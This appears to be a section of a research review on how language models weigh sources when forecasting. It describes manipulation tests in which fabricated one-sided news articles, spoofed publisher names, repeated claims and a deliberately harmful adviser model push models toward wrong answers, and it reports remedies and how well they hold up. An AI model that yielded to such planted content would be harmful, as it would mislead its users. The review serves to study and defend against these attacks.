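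Brier scores need more care, because balancing the cases can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose the forecaster is well calibrated, so events with a 30% forecast happen 30% of the time. If the testers choose cases so that half the events happen, the average scores change as follows.

| Answer given every time | Score when 30% of events happen | Score when half of events happen |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, the forecast | 0.21 | 0.29 |
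| 60%, halfway | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 90%, the claim | 0.57 | 0.41 |

In the balanced set, a model that takes the midpoint between the sources scores higher than one that follows the better source. The testers should therefore score each kind of case separately, then combine the scores, weighting each by how often that kind occurs in a random sample of such disagreements. They should use only the answers from the first two requests, because the later requests contain invented names, false records or artificial copies.

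### How the test can go wrong

Outcomes can leak into the model's input even when they aren't in its training data. A news article with an old date may include a later update, and some dates are wrong. Lu and Zhang found declared publication dates from 1995 to 2029 in a collection of articles from 2024 and 2025. They relied instead on the date when an archiving program collected each page, and confirmed that none of 10,000 retrieved articles came from after the forecast date. A tester who lets a commercial chatbot search the live web doesn't have this protection.

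The wording and order of a prompt can also affect the result. Schuster and colleagues checked this by repeating their comparison of government agencies, newspapers, individuals and social media users. When they labelled the answers 1 and 2 instead of A and B, 12 of the 13 models ranked the four kinds of source as before. Ten did when they rephrased the instruction, and only 8 did when they drew less attention to the sources. The overall ranking across models stayed the same after all three changes, but a test of one model with one prompt could easily have given a misleading result.

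A model's forecast can also depend on whether the question asks about success or failure. Cho and Koshiyama found that most models' probabilities for the two add up to more than 100%. A tester can ask for each probability in a separate conversation and average the two implied chances of success. For example, if a model gives success a 60% chance and failure a 50% chance, the implied chances of success are 60% and 50%, which average 55%. This removes the advantage an outcome gets from being named in the question, but doesn't guarantee a more accurate forecast.

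The extra copies also need a comparison, because any added text may change an answer. Lu and Zhang measured the effect of balanced articles on the same subject and subtracted it from the effect of one-sided ones. Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text of similar length when they tested ways to make models use sources' records. In Qwen3.5-27B, placing the reports before the trusted record of the earlier situation, instead of after it, changed the choice by 41.8 points without the irrelevant text and by 16.0 points with it. Without that comparison, they could have credited the whole improvement to a remedy.

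Researchers who test a remedy must also keep its examples separate from the test questions. *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of how to make models less susceptible to misinformation, kept every test item out of the examples and training data for its remedies, and checked that the examples' wording wasn't too close to that of the test items. Similarly, a model trained on an AI forecast about office work shouldn't be tested on a reworded copy of it.

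### Telling a model how to weigh evidence

The simplest remedies change only the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tried several on three Qwen models, using all 500 of their invented disputes. They first restated the relevant facts, including each observer's past accuracy, just before the question. Another version arranged the same facts by source. They then added a general instruction to consider past reliability, the quality of the evidence, whether reports were independent, and when events happened. The table shows how many points each model's choice shifted in the history swap.

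| Version of the prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text added | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts arranged by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Arranged facts and weighting principle | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Adding the principle increased the shift by 39.2 points in one of the larger models and 47.2 in the other. Arranging the facts by source made little difference by itself. A user might therefore gain more by telling a model how to use forecasters' records than by asking for a table of them.

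The smaller model hardly responded to the records under any version, but its response to whether two reports came from separate evidence rose from 36.2 to 58.2 points with the principle. It seems to have followed the principle's advice about independent evidence but not its advice about past reliability.

Restating facts doesn't help every large model either. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues added each observer's exact number of correct reports to the prompt. The shift rose to 21.7 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 23.0 in Qwen3.6-27B, but stayed at zero in the newer Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers didn't test the weighting principle on that model.

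These disputes have no right answers, so the larger shifts show that the models used the records more, not that they became more accurate. When the researchers added a trusted record that settled a dispute, all three models answered correctly every time, with or without the principle, so the principle did no visible harm in those cases.

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested four other instructions in their experiment with claims from news sites: to reason step by step, to rate the source's reliability before answering again, to combine old and new evidence in proportion to reliability, and to check the original answer before changing it. They report that simple instructions such as rating the source first improved discernment, but different instructions helped with different parts of the problem. A model that resists false claims, for example, may still not change its answer more for a reliable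 site than for an unreliable one.

### Judging the record before seeing the claim

A stronger version of the same idea separates the two judgements completely. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, gave a model the past answers of two other AI systems and asked it to describe how reliable each had been. They then showed it a new question and the two systems' answers, with the description in place of the full history. A persuasive new answer therefore couldn't affect the model's description of either system's record.

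Without any extra training, this raised accuracy on programming problems from 50.0% to 75.7% for Qwen 2.5-3B and from 37.8% to 63.5% for Llama 3.2-3B when the other systems gave answers without explanations. When those systems also explained their answers, the gains fell to about 7 to 8 points. Explanations had already helped the Llama model considerably, so it had less left to gain.

The task was much easier than judging forecasters. Over five earlier rounds, one system had always been right and the other always wrong, and this held on the new question. Real forecasters differ by much less, and their past questions may be unlike the new one. But the procedure would be easy to copy. A model could first collect the scores of a forecasting panel and a vendor, describe how accurate each has been, and only then read their predictions about office work.

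The same experiments show why better answers don't prove better weighing. After ordinary training on this task with explanations, the Qwen model answered 86.5% of a set of mathematics problems correctly. The researchers then made the previously reliable system wrong and the unreliable one right. If the model had learned to trust the system with the better record, it should have done much worse, but its accuracy fell only to 81.1%. It had mostly learned to judge the new explanations. That works for mathematics because a model can check a solution, but it can't check a forecast about 2030 in the same way.

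### Training a model to disregard repetition

Schuster and colleagues trained a model to stop favouring an answer just because the prompt repeated it. Instructions alone had usually failed, except in the largest Llama model, so they trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B to give the same answers with repetition as the original gave without it.

The training minimised

0.2 × D(original without repetition, copy without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original without repetition, copy with repetition)

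where D measures how far the copy's answer probabilities are from the original's. The first term discourages the copy from changing its ordinary preferences, and the second penalises it for responding to repeated text.

They combined this training with an instruction to consider credibility, and tested the model on government agencies and social media users, which hadn't appeared in the training. When an unsourced answer appeared twice against a government agency's answer, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. When the repeated answer came from a social media user instead, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

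This remedy makes a model consistent but doesn't correct its preferences. If the original model prefers a famous newspaper to an accurate but obscure panel, the copy will learn the same preference. The training may have weakened the effect of genuine agreement as well as that of repetition, because it brought the model's response to two users in separate tables closer to its response to two users named in one table. The researchers tested it on only one small model, using tables of invented facts.

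### Reading articles separately and approving sources

Lu and Zhang tested remedies on resolved forecasting questions, so they could measure accuracy as well as resistance to one-sided news. One remedy restricted the system to a list of approved sources, the 2,000 publishers that appeared most often in its news collection. Another made a separate forecast from each article, plus one without any article, and took the median. The last column of the table shows how far fabricated articles supporting "yes" raised the forecasts.

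| Remedy | Brier score on real news | Fabricated articles | Change in forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | Five | +21.5 points |
| Approved publishers | 0.248 | Five from obscure websites | −0.4 points |
| Approved publishers | 0.248 | Five with approved publishers' names | +21.3 points |
| Separate reading | 0.222 | One | +2.8 points |
| Separate reading | 0.222 | Five | +13.2 points |

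The list of approved publishers worked perfectly until someone put an approved publisher's name on the articles. Verifying where each page came from could prevent this, but genuine newspaper articles would still include executives' predictions. The list would also exclude a careful forecaster who publishes on a little-known website.

Separate reading improved accuracy on ordinary news, probably because several articles could no longer push a single forecast up together. Its weakness is that it relies on the median forecast, which is still likely to reflect genuine evidence when two of seven articles are fabricated, but five fabricated articles would largely determine it. A search that returns one panel report and a dozen vendors' pages would have the same problem, even if every page were genuine. Grouping pages by the person who first made the prediction would help, but nobody appears to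 have tested that together with separate reading.

Telling the system to consider base rates and selecting articles more strictly improved the Brier score further, to 0.184. But these changes also made the system more vulnerable to fabricated articles. After subtracting the effect of balanced articles, five fabricated ones moved its forecasts by 22.1 points, compared with 17.9 for the ordinary system. The fabricated articles matched the questions closely, so the stricter filter removed more of the genuine ones. On average, 3.7 of the remaining articles were fabricated, out of at most five, compared with 4.1 out of at most ten before.

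Lu and Zhang also tried removing text that looked machine-written. Such text is unusually predictable to language models, and a filter based on this caught all the fabricated articles while wrongly removing 5% of genuine ones. But when the researchers generated the articles with more random wording, the filter caught only 31%. Models drafted most of RAND's review of AI forecasting, so a filter might also remove a useful source while keeping exaggerated claims that a salesperson wrote without a model's help.

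None of these remedies made the small models good forecasters. Even a score of 0.184 was worse than answering 15% every time, and market prices scored 0.074.

### Tracking an adviser's reliability

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) built software that keeps a running estimate of how much a model should trust an adviser. They tested it with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 24 tasks. The models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, choose the best deal without falling for a scam, or select the code that fixed a security flaw. A second model gave them either helpful or deliberately harmful advice.

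The software makes three separate requests, so that persuasive wording can't affect every judgement. One identifies the action that the adviser recommends. Another rates that action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal) without showing the model the advice itself. The third asks the model what it would do with no advice. The software then updates its trust in the adviser, t, which starts at 0.5. For the first piece of advice, the update is

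new t = 0.5 + 0.5 × |v| × ((1 + v)/2 − 0.5)

where v is the rating. If the model rates the advised action −0.6, trust falls to 0.41. When the adviser and the model disagree, the software follows the adviser only if trust is higher than an estimate of the model's own ability at the task.

The table gives approximate average success rates, calculated from the reported averages and changes. Without advice, the models succeeded about 71% of the time.

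| | With harmful advice | With helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 31% | 91% |
| Warning that advice may be manipulative | 49% | 76% |
| Software that tracks trust | 67% | 74% |

The software raised the success rate by 36.4 points when advice was harmful but lowered it by 17.2 points when advice was helpful. The warning raised it by 18.1 points and lowered it by 15.6 points in the same two cases. A model that ignored every adviser would have succeeded about 71% of the time with either kind of advice, so if good and bad advice were equally common, the software would do no better than ignoring all of it.

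The trust formula helps explain why. If a model's own ability is 0.7, the first piece of advice must be rated about 0.9 to overrule the model's choice. The models rated helpful advice only 0.54 on average, which would raise trust to about 0.57. Robinson and colleagues set the threshold at each model's normal success rate, and note that this gives capable models less reason to follow advice. A lower threshold would let in more advice, both good and bad.

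This approach would be harder to use for long-range forecasts. The software gets no feedback on whether an adviser's suggestions worked, so it relies on the model's own rating of each suggestion. Those ratings were fairly good for scams and faulty code. But a model that already predicts slow progress would give bold forecasts low ratings, which would lower its trust in the people who make them, even if those people had often been right. To avoid this, the software would need to update trust from resolved forecasts.

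### Labelling sources during training

Developers could also teach models about source reliability during training. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, explains that models learn from documents without information about their origin, so they must distinguish sources mainly by style. One possible solution is to put website names in front of training documents, as Gao and colleagues did in their experiments. But such experiments have used small demonstration models without the later training that turns a model into a modern assistant.

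A label helps only if the training data also shows which sources are right. *Taken out of context* (2023) tested this with two fictional outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, that gave conflicting descriptions of each invented chatbot. The training data also included descriptions with no outlet's name, most of which matched the same outlet's version. The models learned to give the more reliable outlet's description at every level of reliability tested. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a similar but small effect using meaningless tags.

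Developers could label each AI forecast with its author and date, and add the outcome once the question resolves. They could then test whether the model gives more weight to new predictions from the more accurate forecasters. Nobody appears to have tried this. The labels would need to name individual forecasters, because a label such as "superforecaster" would teach the model to rely on a group that has underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

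### What an ordinary user can ask for

Most of these remedies require access to a model's training or to the software around it, but users can apply some of them in a prompt. The table lists requests similar to ones researchers have tested.

| Request | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rate each source's reliability before answering | Ashkinaze and colleagues: claims from news sites | Improved discernment |
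| Restate each source's record and weigh the claims by it | Zhang and colleagues: invented disputes | Large effect in two of three models |
| Make a forecast from each article separately, then take the median | Lu and Zhang: resolved questions | Better scores, but weak when most articles share a bias |
| Don't count repetition as evidence | Schuster and colleagues: invented facts | Helped, but usually not enough |
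| Beware of manipulative advice | Robinson and colleagues: practical tasks | Less harm from bad advice, less benefit from good |
| Correct for optimism | Cho and Koshiyama: everyday scenarios | Lowered GPT-5.4's average estimate by 3.6 points |
| Preserve the level of certainty in a summary | Belem and colleagues: scientific findings | Fewer changes, but many remained |

None of these tests used predictions about AI. The requests that name a specific step, such as rating each source, look more promising than general warnings, which can make a model more cautious without making it more discerning.

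Someone asking about office work could combine several of them: "For each prediction you use, tell me who made it and when, what exactly they predicted, what probability they gave, how their earlier forecasts turned out, and what they gain if people believe it. Count predictions from the same person only once. If you can't find a record, say so. Then give me your own probability and explain how much each source affected it." Nobody has tested this wording. The explanation at the end is the least reliable part, because models often fail to report what influenced them.

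The user can check for that influence directly with a small version of the history swap. After removing the forecasters' names, they can paste the two predictions and the forecasters' records into one new conversation, and the same predictions with the records exchanged into another. If the model's probabilities are nearly the same in both conversations each time the user repeats this, the model probably isn't using the records, even if its explanation mentions them.
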